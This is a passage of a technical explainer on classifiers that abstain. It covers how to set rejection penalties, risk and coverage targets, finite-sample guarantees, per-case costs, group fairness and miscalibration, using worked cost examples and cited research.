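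An area can help a researcher decide which of two scoring methods to develop further, but it cannot be used to choose a threshold because it averages over all of them. It can also favor the wrong model for a particular user. Suppose a second classifier has a confidence of 1 on 300 shipments and 0.95 on the other 700. If it answers everything, it makes 35 errors, compared with 79 for the first classifier. Its AURC is 1.7% and its AUGRC is 1.2%, so it looks better on all three measures. But if an error costs $250 on average, the broker's cheapest option with the second classifier is to answer everything, which costs $8,750. The first classifier costs $8,250. It is cheaper at any penalty between 0.025 and about 0.067 because it separates the doubtful shipments better in the range that matters to the broker.

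### Is it worse to set the penalty too high or too low?

If an error costs $250 on average, the correct penalty is 0.06. A broker who uses half that penalty answers only the top group and loses $500 per 1,000 shipments, while one who uses twice that penalty answers three groups and loses $1,200. The difference grows when the penalty is further off. At one fifth of the correct penalty the loss is still $500, but at five times it is $4,700.

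If the penalty d is too low, the classifier sends too many shipments to a specialist, and each unnecessary review wastes at most $15. If d is too high, the classifier answers doubtful shipments itself, and each one loses the expected cost of an error minus the price of a review. For a shipment classified with 0.60 confidence, the expected loss is 0.4 × $250 − $15, or $85. An unsure broker is therefore usually safer with a penalty that is somewhat too low.

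This advice has a limit, because the classifier is highly confident about most shipments. If the broker sets d below 0.01, the specialist also has to check the 500 shipments at 0.99, and the loss jumps to $6,750 because each of those reviews wastes $12.50. Excessive caution would be more expensive with a classifier that had a larger share of its cases at high confidence.

### When is better information worth its price?

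If the broker knew in advance whether the $400 fine would come into force, it could choose the best policy for either outcome. It would then pay $3,550 or $9,750 per 1,000 shipments, or $6,650 on average if the two outcomes are equally likely. Without knowing, the lowest average cost it can achieve is $8,250. Finding out is therefore worth up to $1,600 for a batch of 1,000 shipments, or up to $80,000 for a broker with 50,000 shipments.

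Imperfect information is worth much less. Suppose a lawyer predicts correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the fine comes. If the lawyer predicts a fine, the expected cost of an error is $370 and the broker should answer one group. If the lawyer predicts no fine, the expected cost is $130 and the broker should answer three. The average cost is then $7,780 per 1,000 shipments, so the advice is worth $470. Advice from a lawyer who is right 62.5% of the time or less is worth nothing, because the broker would answer two groups whatever the lawyer predicted.

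The cost of an error is often uncertain because nobody has recorded what happened after earlier ones. Logging these outcomes is cheap if the company already has to correct the errors, but it can be slow. When the broker answers two groups, the classifier makes 15 errors per 1,000 shipments, so it takes almost 7,000 shipments to log 100 errors. If the broker answers only the top group, it takes 20,000. A cautious policy therefore delays the evidence that could show it is too cautious. A single logged error is enough to estimate the cost if every error costs the same, but even 100 may be too few if most errors are cheap and a few are disastrous.

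The cost of an abstention can be just as uncertain, and measuring it requires following up on rejected cases. Suppose an error costs $250, but the broker does not know whether shipments that wait for a specialist also incur a $30 storage charge. An abstention then costs either $15 or $45. If these are equally likely, the expected cost is $30 and d is 0.12, so the broker should answer three groups. If an audit found no storage charge, the broker would switch to two groups and save $1,200 per 1,000 shipments. If it found a charge, the broker would still answer three. The audit is therefore worth $600 per 1,000 shipments on average. Tracing 50 rejected shipments at $20 each would cost $1,000, which the broker could expect to recover after about 1,700 shipments.

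## Can a target error rate or coverage replace the penalty?

An organization that cannot estimate the costs of errors or abstentions can set a target instead. A manager might decide that no more than 3.5% of answers may be wrong, or that the classifier must answer at least 75% of cases. Either target leads to a threshold, and every such threshold is optimal for some value of the penalty d, so the manager has still chosen a penalty, usually without knowing what it is.

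### Ceilings on risk and floors on coverage

Pietraszek named both versions. In the bounded-improvement model, the organization sets a ceiling λ on selective risk and wants as many answers as possible under it:

maximize coverage, subject to selective risk ≤ λ

In the bounded-abstention model, it sets a floor ω on coverage and wants the fewest errors among the answers:

minimize selective risk, subject to coverage ≥ ω

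A limit on reviews sets a minimum coverage. If reviewers can take only 100 of every 1,000 cases, the classifier has to answer at least 90%. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, study this constraint for cases where nobody can specify the penalty for abstaining precisely and the bottleneck is the speed of processing rejected cases.

### Why every version leads to a threshold

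Franc and colleagues proved that both target models have the same kind of optimal rule as the cost model. The system answers if the expected loss of its best answer is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. If the expected loss equals the threshold, the system answers with a fixed probability.

Under either a coverage floor or a risk ceiling, an optimal system answers every case below some error probability and rejects every case above it. Suppose instead that a system answers a case with a 20% chance of error and rejects one with a 5% chance. Swapping the two decisions would keep coverage the same and reduce the expected number of errors by 0.15, so the system is not optimal for a coverage floor. It is not optimal for a risk ceiling either, because after the swap it could answer more cases without exceeding the ceiling. An optimal system also chooses the most probable class whenever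 it answers, since choosing a less probable one adds errors without adding coverage.

To meet a coverage floor, the system answers the cases it is most confident about until it reaches the required coverage. With a risk ceiling of 3.5%, each answer raises the number of errors allowed by 0.035, so answering very safe cases lets the system also answer some with an error risk above 3.5%.

| Confidence | Cases | Errors allowed at 3.5% | Expected errors | Room left so far |
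|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 7.0 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 4.2 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 3.5 | 20 | −14.8 |

The top three groups fit, with room for 1.7 more errors. Each case at 0.80 uses up 0.20 − 0.035 = 0.165 of that room, so the system can answer about 10 of those 100 cases.

It has to choose those 10 at random because their scores are identical. Ties do not matter under the cost model, but here the random choice lets the system meet the target exactly. A company that does not want to treat identical cases differently could reject the whole group and lose one percentage point of coverage. Ties are rare when scores are continuous. Shekhar and colleagues credit Chow with the rule for a limited rejection rate in that simpler case, and they add the random choice to cover all other cases.

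Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the result to systems that must also reject unfamiliar inputs.

### Reading off the implied penalty

Under the 3.5% ceiling, the classifier is wrong on 20% of the last cases it admits. Answering some of these cases and rejecting others is optimal only if both options have the same expected loss, so the implied penalty for abstaining is 0.20. The same reasoning works for any target.

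| Target | Cases answered | Errors | Selective risk | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at most 2% | 667 | 13 | 2.0% | 0.05 |
| Selective risk at most 3.5% | 830 | 29 | 3.5% | 0.20 |
| Selective risk at most 6% | 944 | 57 | 6.0% | 0.40 |
| Coverage at least 75% | 750 | 20 | 2.7% | 0.10 |
| At most 100 reviews | 900 | 43 | 4.8% | 0.20 |

Franc and Prusa's *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* gives the general relation between the ceiling on selective risk and the cost of rejection. The implied penalty is never below the ceiling and can be several times higher, because selective risk is an average over all the answers given. A manager who allows 6% errors probably does not expect the classifier to give some answers with a 40% chance of being wrong, but the classifier gets the most coverage by including such answers while keeping the average at 6%.

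The bounded-improvement model allows errors up to the ceiling even if the technicians have nothing else to do, which can be expensive. For the spare parts company, an error costs $150 and a review costs $12. If technicians never err, the best policy costs $5,850 per 1,000 photographs, while the policy that exactly reaches a 6% error ceiling costs about $9,170.

Some targets determine only a range for the penalty d. A coverage target of exactly 82% falls between two groups, so any penalty from 0.10 to 0.20 would give the same result. Different targets can also imply the same penalty. Every error ceiling between about 3.3% and 5.1% implies a penalty of 0.20, so choosing between 4% and 5% would change only how many of the cases at 0.80 the classifier answers.

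A ceiling can also apply to the overall error rate. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, consider this natural when the budget for harm is fixed. They prefer a limit per answer when only low-risk cases should be answered. A 3.5% ceiling on the overall rate allows 35 errors, so the classifier could answer 860 cases instead of 830. The implied penalty is still 0.20.

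### What another reviewer is worth

With a limit on reviews, the implied penalty is the value of one more review. If the company's technicians can look at only 100 photographs, they review the 80 at 0.60 and 20 of those at 0.80. One more review would avoid 0.20 errors on average, which is worth $30. A review normally costs $12, so the company should be willing to pay up to $18 extra for it, for example in overtime.

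That premium falls as capacity grows. Once the technicians can review 180 photographs, any further reviews go to the group at 0.90, where each review avoids only 0.10 errors on average and the premium is $3. Beyond 300 reviews, more capacity is worth nothing, because reviewing a photograph at 0.95 costs $12 and saves an average of $7.50.

Shekhar and colleagues treat abstentions as free up to the limit. A company that did the same with room for 400 reviews would use all 400 and be $450 worse off than if it stopped at 300. A capacity limit therefore works best alongside a penalty for the direct cost of a review, and the company should use whichever leads to fewer reviews.

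### Are targets easier to justify than costs?

Franc and colleagues argue for targets because the two costs may be in different units. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, and doubt that anyone could set sensible costs for doing so. Guan considers minimizing cost ideal if all the costs are known, but points out that a limit on abstentions requires only the costs of errors.

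People often agree on a target more easily than on a penalty. Two managers who would argue at length about the value of a lost customer may both accept an error rate of 3.5%. But choosing a 3.5% ceiling over 2% means accepting about 16 more errors in exchange for 163 fewer reviews, so the managers have still weighed errors against reviews.

Zhang and Hu (2013), in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem*, object that targets are also hard to set without prior knowledge. They avoid both costs and targets by choosing the thresholds that maximize normalized mutual information, which is roughly the share of the uncertainty about the true class that the classifier's outputs remove. For two classes, they then derive the costs that would have led to the same decisions. Zhang and Hu call these costs objective because they depend only on the data. But it is hard to see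 why they should match anyone's real costs, since the harm from a missed disease does not depend on how many patients in a dataset have it. Zhang and Hu also suggest that people setting their own costs could use the derived ones as a reference point, which seems more defensible.

The best argument against targets is that the implied penalty changes with the mix of cases. According to Franc and colleagues, the threshold in both target models depends on the distribution of the data, while in the cost model it equals the cost of rejection. For example, under a target, a change in the number of cases at 0.99 can change the implied penalty even if the other 500 cases stay the same.

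| Cases at 0.99 | Implied d with a 3.5% risk ceiling | Implied d with a 75% coverage floor | Selective risk with d fixed at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.0% |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.3% |
| 1,200 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.2% |

When easy cases become more common, the error ceiling lets the classifier answer harder ones, down to the group at 0.60. The coverage floor has the opposite effect, because the easy cases almost meet it and the classifier can reject many cases that it used to answer. Neither change is related to the consequences of an error. With a fixed penalty, the classifier answers the same kinds of cases throughout, but selective risk changes and at one point exceeds 3.5%.

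Whether a limit on errors or reviews is acceptable depends on where the limit comes from. If a contract cancels the company's fee when more than 3.5% of answers are wrong, the error rate has a cost of its own and a ceiling on it is appropriate. A limit on reviews is appropriate when the company cannot add technicians. If the number of cases in every group doubles while the technicians can still review only 100, the implied penalty rises from 0.20 to 0.40, as it should, because their time has become scarcer.

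But if each error harms a different person and each review costs about the same, a penalty is better. Whether a patient sees a doctor should not depend on how many easy cases the clinic received that month. An organization that finds targets easier to discuss can still start with a target and calculate the penalty it implies. If that penalty is 0.20, the organization can ask whether the people in charge would accept five reviews to avoid one error. If they would, it can keep d at 0.20 even when the mix of cases changes.

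A classifier may be unable to meet both a coverage target and a selective risk target. The one in the worked example can cover at most 66.7% of cases while keeping selective risk at or below 2%, so it cannot reach 75% coverage within that limit.

### Meeting a coverage target with a sample

The example so far assumes exact error probabilities. In practice, an organization chooses its threshold using a sample, and the result on future cases may be worse. Shekhar and colleagues point out that the cost model does not have this difficulty, because the penalty gives the threshold directly.

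Coverage is the easier target to meet because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The company can score a batch of unlabeled cases and find the threshold that rejects 10% of them. With 1,000 cases, the true rejection rate will typically be within about one percentage point of 10%. Shekhar and colleagues add a safety margin so that the limit on rejections holds with high probability. The margin in their proof is about 77 percentage points for 1,000 cases, which is extremely cautious, so it matters more for the theory than for a small company.

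The number of hard cases varies from day to day, so even an exact threshold would send more than 100 cases to the technicians on nearly half of all days. If cases arrive in daily batches, it is simpler to rank each batch by confidence and refer the 100 cases with the lowest confidence.

### Guaranteeing a risk ceiling

Setting a threshold to meet a ceiling on selective risk requires labeled cases. If the company picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate in the sample is below 3.5%, the error rate on future cases will exceed that ceiling about half the time. This will happen more often if the company has tried many thresholds and kept the one that did best by chance.

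Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure from 2017 deals with both problems. It sorts m labeled cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If n cases pass and e of them are wrong, it calculates an upper bound b on the true selective risk by solving

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/k

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. The right side divides δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, by k, the number of thresholds tried (about log₂ m), because each try is another chance for the bound to fail. If the bound is below the ceiling, the procedure tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time.

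The guarantee assumes that the labeled cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, and that nobody used them to train the classifier or its score. It does not require calibrated scores, but a score that ranks cases badly leads to low coverage, or to a bound that never falls below the ceiling.

Requiring high certainty about selective risk can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the company has 1,000 labeled cases that match the worked example exactly, and wants 95% certainty that selective risk is below 3.5%. The top two groups contain 15 errors in 700 cases, or 2.1%, but the bound is about 4.0%. Only the top group passes, with a bound of about 2.8%, so coverage is 50% instead of the 83% the company could reach if it knew the true error rates. With 2,000 labeled cases and errors at the expected rates, the top two groups would pass. The top three have a true selective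 risk of 3.3%, just under the ceiling, so they would need roughly 70,000 labeled cases to pass.

Geifman and El-Yaniv had more data and a classifier that separated its errors well. They used about 5,000 labeled images from CIFAR-10 and accepted only a 0.1% chance of failure. With a 2% ceiling on the error rate, their system answered 84.7% of a separate test set, and 1.5% of those answers were wrong.

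### Newer guarantees

Recent work uses conformal methods, which compare each new case with a set of labeled calibration cases and don't assume a particular distribution. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) first decide which cases to accept, then give each accepted case a set of possible labels large enough to keep the average loss below a chosen ceiling.

One version recalculates the thresholds for each new case, and its guarantee holds on average. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The other version calculates the thresholds once, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability, but it requires independent cases and a safety margin. With a 3.5% ceiling, the first version needs at least 28 accepted calibration cases. For the second, even 1,000 cases are too few at 95% certainty,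 because the safety margin is at least 4.7 percentage points, which exceeds the ceiling.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 calibration images. With a 10% ceiling and 70% coverage, the reusable version had a risk of 9.6%, but its sets averaged about two and a half labels. Sets of that size may help a doctor who can order another test, but they are less useful to a parts company that has to ship one part.

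Bai and Jin keep the simple choice between answering and abstaining. Their method gives each new case an e-value, a nonnegative number whose product with the unknown loss averages at most 1. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the loss is small, and the system answers when the e-value is large enough. The method requires only exchangeable data and controls the average loss per answer. Its guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's in one respect, because it limits selective risk only on average across calibration samples. The risk could be 2% for half of all calibration samples and 5% for the other half and still average 3.5%.

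A system can also satisfy a ceiling by answering almost nothing. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore certify a risk ceiling, a coverage floor and a minimum utility together. Their method requires at least

32 × ln(32m/δ) / π

labeled cases, where m is now the number of threshold settings and π is the coverage floor. With five settings, 95% certainty and a floor of 60%, that is 431 cases. This is only the entry requirement. By their formula for the risk bound, the top two groups of the worked example would need about 6,400 cases to pass at 3.5%, more than three times as many as with the 2017 procedure, which does not certify coverage or utility. If no setting passes, the method reports that the targets are infeasible.

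When several settings pass, Yu and Liu choose the one with the highest guaranteed utility, which they calculate from the value of each answer and a known cost of abstaining. So the company would still need to estimate the cost of an abstention.

None of these guarantees covers a change in the mix of cases unless the method corrects for it. Suppose the company had enough data to certify the top three groups at 3.5%, and the number of cases with confidence 0.99 then fell from 500 to 300. Selective risk would rise to 4.0%, although every confidence score was still accurate. Bai and Jin extend their method to such changes, where some inputs become more or less common but the chance that an answer is right for a given input stays the same.

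## Should every case carry the same penalty?

A single penalty d can be correct on average but wrong for every case. Suppose the customs broker's fine is now certain but applies only to restricted goods, which make up half the shipments at each level of confidence. A wrong code costs $450 for restricted goods and $50 for ordinary ones. The average is still $250, so the best single penalty is still 0.06.

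| Penalty | Errors, ordinary goods | Errors, restricted goods | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 for all shipments | 7.5 | 7.5 | 300 | $8,250 |
| 0.30 for ordinary, 0.033 for restricted | 23.5 | 2.5 | 290 | $6,650 |

With separate penalties the classifier makes 26 errors instead of 15, but the broker saves $1,600 because most of the errors are now cheap.

### Chow's rule for each case

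The penalty for a case x is

d(x) = expected cost of abstaining on x / expected cost of an error on x

and the classifier should answer when its probability of error on x is below d(x). As with a single penalty, choosing the cheaper option for each case gives the lowest total cost. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives Chow's rule in this way, and the argument doesn't require the penalty to be constant. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, state the rule with a separate cost for each case and extend it to systems that predict a number. If the loss is the squared error, such a system should abstain when the variance of the outcome exceeds the cost of abstaining.

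The system has to know or estimate d(x) before it decides. This is easy in fraud detection, which *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) gives as an example of measurable costs. Missing a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, while a false alarm costs a fixed sum. If a false alarm costs $20 and a manual check $5, then under the earlier formula for unequal errors, the system should check a $50 payment when the probability of fraud is between 0.10 and 0.75. For a $5,000 payment, the lower limit drops to 0.001. Payments below about $7 are never worth checking.

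Costs that depend on the person are more awkward. Suppose a second appointment costs one patient $300 in lost wages and another $100. If a wrong diagnosis would harm both equally, the higher-paid patient has the higher penalty d, so the classifier would send the lower-paid patient to a second appointment more often. A health authority may prefer to count a lost day equally for everyone.

### Costs taken from disagreement

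Kang and Mussmann also look at tasks where nobody has a price for each error. They assume that a mistake on a clear case is worse than one on a borderline case, and they measure clarity in several ways. When several people have labeled a case, its cost is the size of

ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

An error on a comment that all ten annotators call toxic costs 2.40, while an error on one that split them 6–4 costs 0.34, about a seventh as much. The cost-weighted error is the total cost of the classifier's errors divided by the cost of getting every case wrong.

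| Dataset | Task | Source of costs | Error rate | Cost-weighted error | Same, after cost-weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Toxic comments | Annotators' votes | 5.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Turkey | Injured turkeys in barn images | Annotators' votes | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| NHANES | High blood pressure | Distance from 130 mmHg | 21.7% | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| iNaturalist | Wild or cultivated plants | Ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.7% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
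| Synthetic | Artificial data | Formula based on the inputs | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

On Jigsaw, most of the classifier's errors were on comments that annotators disagreed about. On iNaturalist, the classifier did only slightly better on clear cases than on borderline ones.

Cost-weighted training multiplies each example's training loss by its cost. Kang and Mussmann compared it with unweighted training at every coverage, letting the classifiers abstain on their least confident cases. Weighting made little difference on Jigsaw and NHANES. On Turkey, it reduced the cost-weighted error above about 70% coverage but increased it below about 50%. It was worse at every coverage on iNaturalist and better on the synthetic data. Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting helps when a model can predict the costs from the inputs, which the synthetic data allows by design. Consistent with this, weighting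 helped on iNaturalist at full coverage when they retrained the whole image network instead of only its last layer.

If these costs are right, they change when the classifier should abstain. Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as an error on a unanimous comment. Then d is 0.10 for unanimous comments but about 0.71 for those with a 6–4 vote. Since 0.71 is above the two-class limit of 0.5, the classifier should label the 6–4 comments even if it is only guessing. But disagreement is a doubtful measure of harm. Kang and Mussmann warn that some cases may look ambiguous only because the annotators included few members of the group affected.

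### Separate error limits for each class

If an organization can't put a number on the harm from each kind of error, it can limit the error rate in each class. A single limit on the overall error rate gives a rare class little protection. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an error rate of 5% but misses every sick patient.

Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, look for the classifier that abstains least while keeping the error rate for each class within a limit. The classifier learns one region of cases that could be healthy and another of cases that could be sick, and each region may leave out only the permitted share of its class. It abstains where the regions overlap. With limits of 5%, it could miss 2.5 of the 50 sick patients on average. These limits do not cap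 selective risk, because if the classifier abstained on 40 of the sick patients, it could still be wrong about 2.5 of the other ten.

Kalan and colleagues prove that such a classifier's excess abstention shrinks with the square root of the number of labeled cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case. The classifier may also exceed each class's limit by a margin that shrinks as it sees more examples of that class. With 9,900 healthy patients and 100 sick ones, the margin for the sick patients is about ten times as wide as for the healthy ones.

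Allowing no margin over the error limits can greatly increase abstention. In one problem that Kalan and colleagues construct, the best rule just meets the limits and never abstains, but every available rule that stays strictly below both limits abstains on all cases. Randomization can keep the average error within the limit. If the limit is 5% and the learned region may leave out 6% of its class, the system uses that region with probability 5/6 and otherwise never rules the class out. The average error is then at most 5%, but the system abstains more often. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* instead limits rejections in each class, as MOBA does.

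Chow's rule decides each case separately, which no longer works when the goal is a low selective risk in each class. Rejecting one sick patient leaves fewer sick patients who receive a prediction, so each remaining error among them adds more to that class's selective risk. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* that Chow's rule is not optimal for the average of the selective risks across groups of classes. The best rule weights each class probability and compares the largest result with a threshold that varies by case. When there are two classes and each is its own group, this reduces to one constant threshold per class.

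### How one threshold can widen gaps between groups

A group of people or images often includes members of several classes. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested selective classification on five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading clues, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to recognize fluid around the lung by the tube used to treat it. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may still be waiting for treatment.

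Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing:

- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On CelebA, where models identify hair color in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as coverage fell.
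- On the X-rays, a set of online comments and a set of bird photographs (Waterbirds), it rose at some coverages and fell at others.

Jones and colleagues explain this through each group's distribution of confidence. They count confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, with zero meaning complete uncertainty. The classifier abstains when this signed confidence is within a threshold distance of zero. Suppose signed confidence in one group is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so 84% of answers are right. Rejecting everything between −1 and 1 raises accuracy on the remaining answers to 96%. In another group with the same standard deviation, the mean is −0.25 and 40% of answers are right. The same threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 32%.

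This cannot happen if the scores are calibrated within each group, because a higher score then always means a lower error rate. Calibration over all cases combined does not prevent it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases in the worked example belong to group B and the rest to group A. Each confidence level contains the same number of errors as before, but 15 of the 27 errors in the top three levels are in group B. In the two lowest levels, the scores are accurate for both groups.

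| Group | Cases | Errors if all answered | Selective risk | Coverage at d = 0.15 | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 52 | 5.8% | 86% | 12 | 1.6% |
| B | 100 | 27 | 27% | 50% | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 79 | 7.9% | 82% | 27 | 3.3% |

Abstention more than halves the overall selective risk, but in group B the risk rises and half of the cases get no answer.

Newer models can behave the same way. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. For one model, LAION CLIP, with the simple labels "waterbird" and "landbird", reducing coverage from about 90% to 70% lowered overall selective risk from 37.2% to 34.7% but raised the highest selective risk for any combination of bird and background from 73.0% to 78.6%.

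Sahoo and colleagues also prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of the group. This condition is strict, but the gaps are not always large. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports that, at 80% coverage, models that track students' knowledge abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for each gender. However, the rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

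### Thresholds for each group

An organization could give group B its own threshold. To raise B's coverage from 50% to 82%, the classifier would have to make about 20 errors in every 82 answers, even if its estimated error rates were correct at each level of confidence. The least certain cases it answered would have a 40% chance of error, so the implied penalty for abstention would be 0.40 for B, compared with 0.15 for A. In effect, the organization would treat one error as equal to 2.5 abstentions in group B, but to almost seven in group A. That is hard to defend as fair to B unless abstentions do its members unusual harm.

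Keeping the same penalty and correcting the scores has the opposite effect. In this example, answers for group B are wrong 20% of the time even at a stated confidence of 0.99. At d = 0.15 the classifier should therefore reject all 100 of B's cases. The total loss falls from 54 to 46.5, but nobody in group B gets an automatic answer. This may be acceptable if a competent reviewer sees those cases promptly, but not if the cases join a long queue.

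Only a better model, not a different threshold, can give B both high coverage and few errors. Jones and colleagues had some success with a training method that minimizes the worst group's loss. With models trained this way, the worst group's accuracy improved on every dataset as coverage fell, although small gaps remained on two. The method requires each example's group label during training but not afterwards.

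Changing the confidence score is less reliable. Sahoo and colleagues replaced the margin between the two highest-scoring classes with the score of the top class alone. On Waterbirds, at a target of 80% coverage, this cut the gap between overall coverage and coverage of the least-answered group from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6. Overall selective risk rose by about two points. On NICO++, a set of photographs of everyday objects in different settings, the same change raised the worst group's selective risk by 5 to 7 points. For one model, the change was no better than adding random noise to the margin.

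### Abstaining on answers that look unfair

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) proposes IFAC, which also rejects answers that seem discriminatory. IFAC first searches for subgroups, such as women in sales aged 60 to 69, that the classifier treats differently from otherwise similar people. If a case belongs to one, IFAC compares the outcomes of the most similar people inside and outside a reference group, such as white men, and marks the answer as unfair if the difference is large. It passes confident but unfair answers to a person, along with the comparison, and reverses unfair answers with low confidence.

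Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on predicting who has a high income. The table shows how often a random forest, a standard type of classifier, predicted a low income for people who had a high one.

| Method | White men | Black women | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 33% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstain on low confidence, 80% coverage | 26% | 67% | 83% |
| IFAC, 80% coverage | 37% | 49% | 80% |

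IFAC narrowed the gap, partly by making more such errors about white men than the classifier made without abstaining. The improvement was smaller in a test on predicting reoffending. The figures for Black women are uncertain by about ten points.

### Small groups and the law

Any remedy defined by groups needs enough data on each group. In the worked example, 15 errors in 50 answers are compatible with a true error rate of 19% to 44%, so a sample of that size could not show that abstention had made things worse for B. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small groups, such as those defined by race, gender and age together, often raise false alarms, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. But *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that using only broad groups can hide differences between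 the smaller groups within them.

The law can restrict both uniform and group-specific thresholds. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) apply the UK's Equality Act 2010 to systems that withhold uncertain predictions from a human decision-maker. They argue that a uniform threshold could be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, for instance by sending its members' loan applications to slower and less consistent manual review. The lender could defend the threshold as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, but would have to consider less discriminatory alternatives. Sargeant and colleagues list better calibration, group-specific thresholds, and showing the uncertain prediction with a warning.

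Group-specific thresholds carry a legal risk. A lender that set a different threshold for applicants of one race would be treating people differently because of race. If it treated anyone less favorably as a result, that could be direct discrimination, which the Act almost never allows a lender to justify. Training a better model avoids this problem because the same threshold then applies to everyone.

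A penalty can also depend on how much an abstention burdens a particular person. In the Thai eye clinics, a rejected image was harder on patients without a car. A penalty based on travel time would reflect this without using race or sex, although the clinic would still have to check whether patients who live far away received many more wrong answers.

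## What happens when the classifier's confidence is wrong?

Even the right penalty leads to wrong decisions if the classifier's confidence is wrong. Suppose the 120 cases at 0.90 in the worked example are right only 80% of the time. At d = 0.15 the threshold is 0.85, so the classifier answers them and makes 24 errors, which add 24 to the loss. Rejecting them would have added only 120 × 0.15, or 18, so answering them raises the total loss from 60 to 66. Selective risk is 4.8%, rather than the 3.3% expected from the scores.

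Some wrong scores do no such harm. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the loss from miscalibration for any decision between two options. When the options are answering and abstaining, it becomes

loss per case = |true accuracy − t| if the score is on the wrong side of t, otherwise 0

For the group at 0.90 this is 0.05 per case, or 6 in total. If instead the 500 cases at 0.99 were right only 90% of the time, the classifier would make 50 errors where its user expected 5. Even then, answering would have a lower expected loss than abstaining, so changing the threshold would not help.

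Average calibration error therefore poorly predicts how much recalibration will improve decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets at 11 thresholds. Standard measures of calibration error hardly correlated with the gain from recalibrating, while an estimate based on the formula above explained 88% of the variation in that gain.

### Wrong scale and wrong order

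Scores have the wrong scale if they rank cases correctly but are too high or too low. They have the wrong order if the classifier is more likely to be right on some lower-scoring cases than on some higher-scoring ones. The table shows the total loss in the worked example at d = 0.15 under three faults.

| Fault | Loss at a threshold of 0.85 | Lowest loss at any threshold | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
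| The group at 0.90 is right 80% of the time | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| The group at 0.90 is right 80% of the time and the group at 0.80 is right 90% of the time | 66 | 60 | 55 |
| Half of the group at 0.90 is always right and the other half is right 80% of the time | 54 | 54 | 51 |

In the first row, raising the threshold to 0.92 removes all of the avoidable loss. In the second, the classifier should answer when its confidence is 0.80 and abstain when it is 0.90. No choice of penalty can achieve this, because any threshold low enough to accept 0.80 also accepts 0.90. Replacing each confidence score with the accuracy measured at that score would work here, but only because it reverses the order of the two groups.

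In the third row the scores are perfectly calibrated. The loss comes from treating two kinds of case alike, because nothing computed from the score can separate them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this grouping loss and show that it does the most harm near the threshold. They use the spread of true accuracies within a group to calculate lower and upper limits on the harm. For this group the limits are 0.6 and 3.7 error-units, and the actual harm is 3.

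A wrong scale is much easier to repair. The operator can recalibrate the scores on labeled cases that were not part of the training data, or use the same cases to find a better threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the two repairs lead to the same decisions if accuracy never falls as the score rises. Recalibrated scores work for any penalty, but a threshold has to be tuned again when the penalty changes. Either repair can go wrong on a small sample. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on a group of cases, about one in ten samples of 120 such cases will contain 18 errors or fewer instead of the expected 24, and the operator would then see no reason to reject them.

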